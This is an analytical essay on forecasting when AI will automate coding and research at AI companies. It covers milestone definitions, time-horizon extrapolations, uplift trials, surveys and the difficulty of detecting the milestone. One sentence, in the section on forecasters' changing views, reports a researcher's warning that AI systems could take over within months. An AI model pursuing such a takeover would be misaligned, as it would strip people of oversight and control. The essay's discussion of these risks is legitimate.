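*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. It compares each company's internal 80% time horizon with the horizon that METR's trend would imply for a model with the same benchmark score. The implied horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the curve in AI 2027, the ratios were 111 and 114. The gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than either projection.

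Part of the larger ratio may come from the known error in the AI 2027 graph. But the first comparison does not depend on that graph, and it fits METR's warning that its findings apply to well-specified tasks. A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would only mean that AI needs a longer benchmark horizon to automate research. A growing gap would be more serious, because progress on real work would be slower than the index suggests. The November forecasters no longer relied mainly on the time horizon, so Naam's figures do not directly refute their dates. But the figures are a reason to ask whether AI has recently improved as much at research as it has on AECI.

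### How other forecasters changed their views

Several forecasters who commented on METR's report came to expect rapid progress soon, but they were not all predicting the same event. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but this was not her median forecast. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quoted, extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation and got Claude leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His result agrees with what Lifland and colleagues got from the same kind of data, so it adds little independent support.

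In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) also collected reactions from people outside the AI Futures Project. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until developers have much better alignment and security. His warning did not include a probability that SAR will exist within that time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, a later date for a more demanding milestone.

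Mowshowitz put the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody had slowed development. He agreed with the direction of the AI Futures Project's change but worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He was cautious because past observations are noisy, and when growth is exponential, a small error in the rate of acceleration can change the predicted date a lot.

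## Is the milestone well defined?

A forecaster can change a predicted date just by reading the milestone's definition differently. In "Six Milestones for AI Automation", a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra warned that definitions matter more as a milestone gets closer. For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of the time remaining. The superhuman coder (SC) and the Automated Coder (AC) have more exact definitions than most milestones in AI forecasting, but some cases are still hard to decide.

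### Where coding ends and research begins

SC includes implementing experiments but excludes thinking of them and deciding which to run first. These tasks are hard to separate in practice. Suppose a researcher asks an AI to test whether a new training method beats the current one. The AI has to decide how carefully to tune each method, how many runs to do and what to measure. If the new method does worse, the AI has to work out whether the method is bad or the code has a bug. If it makes these decisions badly, the experiment could be worthless even if the code is correct.

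In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt counts setting up experiments among the parts of machine-learning research that can require taste and judgement. He also asked an AI to improve something that was already well optimised, and estimated that it made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. The AI was weak at finding good ideas and choosing between them, which the SC definition treats as research. It also spent a lot of time waiting for runs to finish, which looks more like a failure of implementation, though avoiding it takes some sense of which runs are worth waiting for.

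Kwa suggested in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that coding and research taste might be two ends of one spectrum from small tasks to large ones. The AI Futures Model treats them as separate skills and budgets 5% of a company's compute for coding and 1% for research taste.

The overlap would matter little if every AI that could code at this level also had good research taste. In a footnote to their forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the first superhuman coder would be at roughly the 80th percentile of researchers for taste, with a 20% chance that it would already equal or beat the best. But Greenblatt thought, from experience, that AI's taste was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks, so the first AI to automate most coding could still be a poor judge of experiments.

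A list of the tasks that an SC or an AC has to do would make the boundary clearer, but neither definition includes one. Epoch AI has divided research at a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories, and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. A forecaster could mark which of these tasks each milestone requires.

### A team that no longer exists

An AC working on its own has to match a present-day company's human coders working without AI. The leading companies no longer have a coding team that works without AI. According to Kwa, Greenblatt thought that AI was already writing more than 70% of Anthropic's code in October 2025, though most of it was low-value. By the time an AC arrives, many engineers will have spent years supervising AI agents, and AI will have written much of the code they maintain.

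In April 2026, AI Futures Project used a simpler test, whether the company would rather lose its engineers or its AI. This test depends on what the company is like when the AI arrives. If the company has relied on AI for years, it might do worse without AI than it did in 2025, so an AI could pass this test before it could match the 2025 team. In a similar test that Greenblatt uses, the choice is between firing people and going back to the AI of 2020. This defines what counts as working without AI, but the engineers would still be out of practice at it.

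The amount of compute that the 5% limit allows an AC also depends on the year. At the growth rates Kwa assumed in his simpler model for METR, the compute available per engineer would grow by 30% a year, slightly more than doubling over three years. If the cost of running AI falls tenfold a year, a three-year difference in the year chosen would move the milestone's date by only about four months.

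Ignoring cost altogether makes a much larger difference. One commenter on the December model imagined an AC that existed in 2031 but was too expensive to use until 2035. A forecaster answered that the AC would arrive in 2035, because its definition includes efficiency, and that the 2031 system would only be a very expensive one with the same abilities. Someone who defines an AC as only an AI that can do all the coding would say 2031.

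### Passing the test while people are still better

Suppose a software project would take a company's engineers 100 days without AI, with 80 days spent on routine programming and 20 on difficult design and debugging. An AI can do the routine part in two days but needs 60 days for the difficult part.

| Who does the work | Routine part | Difficult part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers alone | 80 days | 20 days | 100 days |
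| AI alone | 2 days | 60 days | 62 days |
| Each does what it is better at | 2 days | 20 days | 22 days |

If the company had to choose between the AI and its human coders, it would keep the AI, so the AI passes the test. But people are still three times faster at a fifth of the work, and firing them would make the project take almost three times as long.

In this example, losing the engineers cuts the company's speed by 65% and losing the AI cuts it by 78%. These add up to more than 100% because the AI and the engineers are good at different things. Cotra makes the same point about farming. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall by 100% without people, because machines cannot run a farm by themselves. So knowing how much a company gains from AI is not enough to tell whether it could do without people.

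Cotra defines parity as the point at which losing the people would do less damage than losing the AI, and supremacy as the point at which removing the people would increase output. AC is roughly parity in coding. The AI in the example has reached parity but would fail a stricter test Cotra used earlier in the year, in which firing the technical staff slows progress by less than 25%. Greenblatt's threshold for full automation is stricter still, at about 5%. The choice of threshold may not matter much in practice. Greenblatt put the chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028 at 30% and full automation by then at 26%, so he apparently expects full automation to follow soon after parity.

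The example also exposes an ambiguity in the definition of SC, which requires each agent to do coding tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer "on average". Suppose the engineers in the example are all as good as the best one. The AI is 40 times faster than them on 80% of the work and three times slower on the rest. The average of these speeds, weighted by the engineers' time, is 32, so the AI passes. But the engineers take 100 days in total and the AI takes 62, so by total time it is only 1.6 times faster and fails. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* offers a stricter reading, in which an SC has to outdo all research engineers at every pure engineering task, including the one that most holds up the work. The AI in the example would clearly fail this test too, because it is slower than the engineers on 20% of the work.

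Uplift doesn't show whether an AI is an AC either. Together, the AI and the engineers finish in 22 days instead of 100, an uplift of about 4.5, far below the 20 or 32 that the forecasters associate with AC. An AI could also have a higher uplift and fail. If it did 98 days of the work in one day but could not do the last two days' work at all, the project would take three days with the engineers' help, an uplift of 33, but would never be finished without them. A reader of the April update from AI Futures Project asked whether a 10-fold or 100-fold speedup would count as automated coding if the company still could not lay off its engineers, and under the preference test it would not.

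### What a horizon of 100 years could mean

To use METR's trend, forecasters had to convert these definitions into task lengths. Their median estimates ranged from Jurkovic's 1.5 months for SC to Lifland's 125 years for AC. By August 2026, AI Futures Project was unsure whether any finite task length corresponds to AC.

Even a three-year horizon is hard to interpret. It could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project if a manager gives it the same feedback, or that it can do the whole project independently. In a January note, METR (2026) wrote that there was no right answer, because none of its tasks involve repeated exchanges with a person. Its tasks are also self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. The forecasters said they meant a hypothetical extension of METR's suite, so a horizon of 125 years refers to tasks that nobody has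 written.

The 100 years could mean the combined work of a team, such as 50 engineers working for two years. In that case no single engineer does a 100-year task, and no single agent in a team of AI agents might need to either. A reader of the December post argued that METR had tested models with only basic supporting software. With better software that divided a project into parts and checked each one, an AI with a much shorter horizon might be able to do the same work. One of the forecasters agreed that it would be reasonable to lower the requirement somewhat for this reason. Another commenter defended the high figure as an allowance for tacit knowledge, which experienced staff have but never wrote down.

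In the discussion under the December post from AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo pointed to a toy model that doesn't require anyone to work for 100 years. In an example with invented numbers, a person's score on a project starts at zero and rises by one point an hour, while an AI's score starts at 10 but rises by only half a point an hour. The person catches up after 20 hours, which is the AI's horizon. If the AI gained 0.99 points an hour, the person would need 1,000 hours, or six months of work. At 0.99995 points an hour, the person would need 200,000 hours, or 100 years. If the AI gained at least one point an hour, the person would never catch up, and the horizon would be infinite.

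A horizon of 100 years would then describe an AI that loses its lead over people very slowly. The physicist who had argued for a steady trend objected that scores do not rise in straight lines, because both people and AI eventually stop improving. Kokotajlo agreed, but said that curves gave the same qualitative result. The model gives a meaning to very long horizons, but it also shows why they make poor thresholds. A company would hardly notice the difference between an AI that gains 0.99 points an hour and one that gains 0.99995, yet the second has a horizon 200 times as long.

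The required horizon also depends on how much of the coding an AC has to do. Suppose AI could do 20% of a company's coding at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, while its horizon grew eightfold to half an hour. The ratio of automated to remaining work then rose 2.4-fold, from 0.25 to 0.6. The table is based on the assumptions that this ratio keeps rising 2.4-fold each time the horizon grows eightfold, and that the horizon keeps growing eightfold a year.

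| Share of coding that AI can do | Horizon at that point | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 months | Early 2029 |
| 95% | 11 months | Late 2029 |
| 99% | 46 years | Late 2031 |

Going from 90% to 99% adds almost three years and lengthens the horizon from months to more than a career. On a curve like this the share never reaches 100%, so no finite horizon would be long enough if an AC had to do all of the coding. The AI Futures Model avoids this problem by using a curve that levels off at 105% by default and placing AC where the curve crosses 100%. Kwa called the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. The preference test is less strict than requiring an AC to do all of the coding, since the AI in the 62-day example passes it while people are still better at a fifth of the work.

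### One horizon or several?

Greenblatt found that an AI's horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. For software tasks that require no new ideas and whose results can be checked easily and with few resources, he estimated that the 50% horizon of public models at the start of March 2026 was between a month and several years. That was about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, and he thought the ratio could plausibly be well above 100. He had expected a ratio of only about 4. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, the horizon was a third to a half as long as on METR's suite.

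Greenblatt's evidence included two large software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 person-years. After one or two hours of written guidance, much of it reusable, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. The code was poor, but one of the programs equalled or nearly equalled a complex commercial product in some respects. The AI could write its own tests and keep changing the program until it passed them, so it could usually recover from a bad decision. Greenblatt thought this ability had already made the horizon grow superexponentially for such tasks, which does not mean that it does so for others.

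Part of the difference may come from how easily people could divide these projects. A large team could copy an existing program by having each member fix one failing test, with nobody spending more than a few days on it. If forecasters measured the horizon by how long each member had to work on the project, some of these multi-year tasks would count as taking only days.

By Greenblatt's ratios, a system with a 10-hour horizon on METR's suite would have a horizon of about 200 hours on easily checked tasks and three to five hours on typical company tasks. The longest horizon is 40 to 60 times the shortest, or between five and six doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, two forecasters who both require a one-month horizon could disagree by about two years just because they have different tasks in mind. Typical company tasks are the closest to what an AC has to do, but outsiders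 have the least data on them.

The success rate has a similar problem. Greenblatt notes that it mostly reflects some tasks being harder for the AI than others, rather than random failure at any one task. An AI with an 80% success rate might therefore fail at the same fifth of the tasks every time, and trying again would not help. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic thought that an AI as uneven as those of the time might need a success rate above 90% to be an SC, but they settled on 80% because they expected an SC to be much more well-rounded. Greenblatt's results a year later suggest that AI could become extremely good at some kinds of coding while remaining uneven.

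### Why forecasters still use it

AC is much less ambiguous than artificial general intelligence (AGI). In its December post, AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The definitions sound similar, but the dates are 69 years apart. The forecasters largely stopped using the term AGI, except as a loose label, and defined narrower milestones such as AC. AC is most ambiguous about the last few per cent of the coding, which tasks set the horizon, and whether cost counts. In the examples above, each of these ambiguities moves the date by two to four years.

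Forecasters also have to state their assumptions when the threshold is concrete. The physicist and Kokotajlo, for example, could trace their disagreement to the shape of the trend and the required horizon. Two people who only said "AGI by 2030" would have trouble finding out whether they agreed.

The forecasters' move from horizon to uplift reduces the ambiguity further, though less than their choice of a single number suggests. If an AI could pass the preference test at an uplift of 4.5, as in the 62-day example, and uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, AC would arrive 12 months before uplift reached 20 and 16 months before it reached 32. That difference is substantial, but the choice of required horizon can move the date by more than three years.

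The exact definition matters less to someone who mainly wants to know when AI will speed up research. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt imagines an AI that does easily checked tasks a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people but is no better than current AI at anything else. This AI could fail the test for AC, yet he thinks it would massively accelerate AI research, perhaps by getting large improvements out of small experiments alone.

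## Could anyone tell when the milestone has been reached?

The arrival of an Automated Coder (AC) might go unnoticed. A company with an AC would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, but it has no reason to do either and may well work fastest with both. To recognise the milestone, its managers would have to compare working without the engineers to working without the AI, and they would never observe either situation.

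Outsiders see even less, because METR's regular tests cover public models and the first AC may be an internal model. Even after METR visited Anthropic, readers could not see most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the company had redacted it.

Companies have published some data voluntarily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) argued that AI companies should be required to report publicly on their progress towards AI that improves itself, and promised to keep publishing even if they weren't. Naam thought OpenAI had set the standard and Google was starting to follow it, but called Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expected AI to double its pace of progress.

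The milestones companies announce may not correspond to AC. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic's policy threshold is met when overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Engineers working with AI could meet that threshold long before AI could replace them. A company could also reach AC without doubling its pace. At the low end of Jurkovic's range, a superhuman coder, which is a stronger system than AC, speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2 and overall progress by a factor of 1.5.

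OpenAI has already declared one milestone reached, the "automated research intern" that it had promised for September 2026. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same report, OpenAI said that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This is consistent with the definition, which allows for human direction, but a reader who saw only the announcement might have pictured a more independent system.

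### Time horizons

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports METR's latest time-horizon results. Public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On the coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

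Even so, METR is a long way from being able to test for AC. In April, Kokotajlo required a horizon of one year of human work at 80% success. A working year is 74 times as long as 27 hours, and to test at that length, METR would first need people to do the tasks to find out how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that even for 32-hour tasks, having two people do each of 50 tasks would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

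At the same hourly rate, 50 year-long tasks would require 200,000 hours of work and cost more than $60 million. The people doing them would also need a year to finish. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow tenfold while METR waited for the results.

Estimates of long horizons are also imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the November pace. Cotra attributes the imprecision to the small number of very long tasks, many of which had guessed rather than measured times, and to a nearly saturated benchmark. METR's new tasks should help with the saturation.

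The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress, so forecasters can tolerate that uncertainty, but someone judging whether a particular system has passed a threshold needs an accurate horizon.

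METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results bear more on the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) than on AC, since an AI could write all of a company's code without being able to design a good evaluation.

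### Trials with and without AI

A controlled trial measures how much faster people work with AI, so it doesn't need to settle how long a task has to be. Kokotajlo took his rough lower bound of 1.04 from a METR trial that began in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in an earlier study. The developers had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks from their own open-source projects. They described each task before METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it.

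AI sped up the returning developers by a factor of about 1.2 and the new ones by 1.04. The intervals are wide, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. In the earlier study, which used early-2025 tools, developers took 19% longer with AI.

METR thought these figures were probably too low because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably kept more of the keen AI users away, and 30% to 50% of developers told METR they had held back some tasks. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

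Suppose, for example, that a developer has nine tasks that each take five hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. The ten tasks take 65 hours without AI and 47 with it, a speedup of about 1.4. If the developer holds back the tenth task, the trial will show no speedup.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how much time the first task had taken. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* concludes that controlled measurement has become nearly impossible because the keenest users will no longer serve as a control group. Engineers at an AI company close to AC will be even less willing to do so.

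METR has since piloted a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

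Because everyone does the same task, participants can't withhold tasks that suit AI best. However, the trial measures only the gain from one model to the next. Multiplying the gains from a series of such trials could give an estimate of the gain since some earlier date, but only if each gain carried over to other kinds of work. It might not, because making a script faster is unusually easy to score. Every team also includes a person, whereas AC depends on what AI can do without one.

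### What staff report

Asking the people who use the AI is the simplest method and has given the highest figures. Anthropic's April 2026 survey produced a geometric mean of 4. (A geometric mean limits the influence of extreme answers. For answers of 2 and 8, it is 4, while the ordinary average is 5.) By October, according to Tadepalli, informal Slack polls had reached 12. Staff had answered by choosing an emoji, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

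Survey estimates of the speedup depend heavily on how the question is worded and who is asked. A September 2025 survey of heavy Claude Code users at Anthropic found a median speedup of 1.25x, while O'Reilly reports that 132 Anthropic engineers surveyed in late 2025 claimed a 50% productivity boost, twice the gain in the first survey.

Tadepalli suggests two reasons why the later reports may be too high. People may give a large multiple more readily than the equivalent percentage. He doubts that anyone who answers "12 times" would also claim to be 1,100% more productive. They may also be thinking of their best days. He wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours instead of a working week, a fivefold speedup, but he does not believe that AI makes all of his work five times faster. If AI makes a fifth of someone's work 12 times faster and does not affect the rest, the whole job goes only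 1.2 times as fast.

Inflated reports could still show a trend if the inflation stayed constant. But to show that AC had arrived, their absolute level would have to be accurate, and respondents have less and less recent experience of working without AI to compare with.

### What researchers would give up

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) asked researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. This question is harder to answer carelessly. The median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli inferred from this that frontier AI made researchers about 1.3 times as fast.

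His figures fit the same square-root rule that the AI Futures Model uses for coders, in which a team with a quarter of the people works half as fast. A team that gives up 40% of its people keeps 60%, and works at √0.6, or 77%, of its former speed. If the researchers consider this a fair price for the better AI, the AI must make up for the loss:

uplift = 1/√(1 − 0.4) = 1.29

By the same rule, a company with an AI uplift of 7 would do as well with the AI and one forty-ninth of its researchers as with all of them and no AI, so it should be willing to give up 98% of them to keep the AI. Tadepalli gives 91% as the equivalent loss of experiment compute. The table extends both calculations to other uplifts, with the compute column scaled from his 91%.

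| Uplift | Share of researchers worth giving up | Share of experiment compute worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 41% | 28% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 4 | 94% | 82% |
| 7 | 98% | 91% |
| 12 | 99.3% | 95% |
| 20 | 99.75% | 98% |

Tadepalli considers 98% absurd and suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject it if asked. If so, they don't really believe the uplift they report.

 

Part of the gap arises because the 1.3 figure is relative to GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so the uplift over having no AI is larger. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.25 times as fast, the total uplift would be about 1.6, or 2.6 if it made them twice as fast. For the total to reach 7, GPT-5.2 alone would have had to make them more than five times as fast, which hardly anyone claimed for the models of that time.

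The headcount answer could also be too low if researchers are reluctant to give up colleagues for reasons unrelated to output, but the compute answer doesn't have that problem and also gives about 1.3. A stronger objection is that nobody knows whether the square-root rule holds for a company that loses nearly all its staff. If larger teams were more useful than the rule implies, an uplift of 7 would be worth fewer people. With an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, that uplift would be worth 94% of the staff, and OpenAI's 40% would imply an uplift of 1.4. The two estimates would still be far apart, but they come from different companies, and Anthropic's AI may help its researchers more.

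Of these methods, a trade-off question comes closest to the definition of AC, in which a company gives up all its engineers in exchange for the AI. The rule can't be used to determine when a company would accept that trade, because no finite uplift is worth 100% of the staff. At a company with 200 engineers, an uplift of 14 is worth 199 of them. Whether the company could also do without the last one depends on whether there is any coding that AI can't do, and a question about percentages is a poor way to find out.

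### Records of real work

Companies can also look at what their agents do. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that this spending had recently been doubling about monthly. These figures measure how much the agents run, so an agent that spends eight hours on a false start still adds a full workday. OpenAI acknowledged that such figures are easy to gather but hard to interpret. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company had much more compute by then.

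Success rates are more informative. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, according to OpenAI's November data, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Records like these can rule the milestone out, because a company whose agents fail at three quarters of an important kind of coding does not have an AC.

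The rate at which agents succeed at delegated tasks does not reliably confirm that the milestone has been reached, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI found that its staff handed over longer and higher-level tasks as the agents improved, so the success rate could stay flat while ability rose. The rate could also be high because people kept the hardest work for themselves.

### Just before and just after

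Most of these measurements would change little as a company reached AC. The table compares their probable results a month or two before and after.

| Method | Shortly before AC | Shortly after AC |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Probably beyond the longest tasks METR can time | The same |
| Trial against no AI | Hardly any engineers willing to work without AI | The same |
| Staff reports | A large multiple | A slightly larger multiple |
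| Trade-off question | Nearly all of the engineers | All of the engineers |
| Company records | Engineers step in on some hard tasks | Engineers still step in where it saves time |
| AI alone on whole projects | Slower than engineers without AI, or unable to finish | At least as fast as engineers without AI |

The methods also give different estimates of current uplift. The trade-off method gives 1.6 after a modest allowance for GPT-5.2, while the Slack polls give 12. If the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumed for coding, going from 1.6 to 12 would take about 21 months. Someone relying on one method could therefore announce AC more than a year before someone relying on another.

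Only the test in the last row would show a change in kind. A company could run it by giving its AI a sample of real projects with no human help and comparing the time it takes with the time similar projects took before engineers had AI. The sample would need to be large, because projects the AI cannot complete may be rare. If 2% of projects contain something the AI cannot do, a sample of 50 would miss all of them 36% of the time, and the company would need about 150 projects to reduce that risk to 5%. Some of those projects would take months, even for an AI.

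The company would have to pay for this test while its engineers and AI were getting more done together. An outside evaluator would need to run the unreleased model on the company's own code, and METR did not have unrestricted access to either during its eleven weeks at Anthropic.
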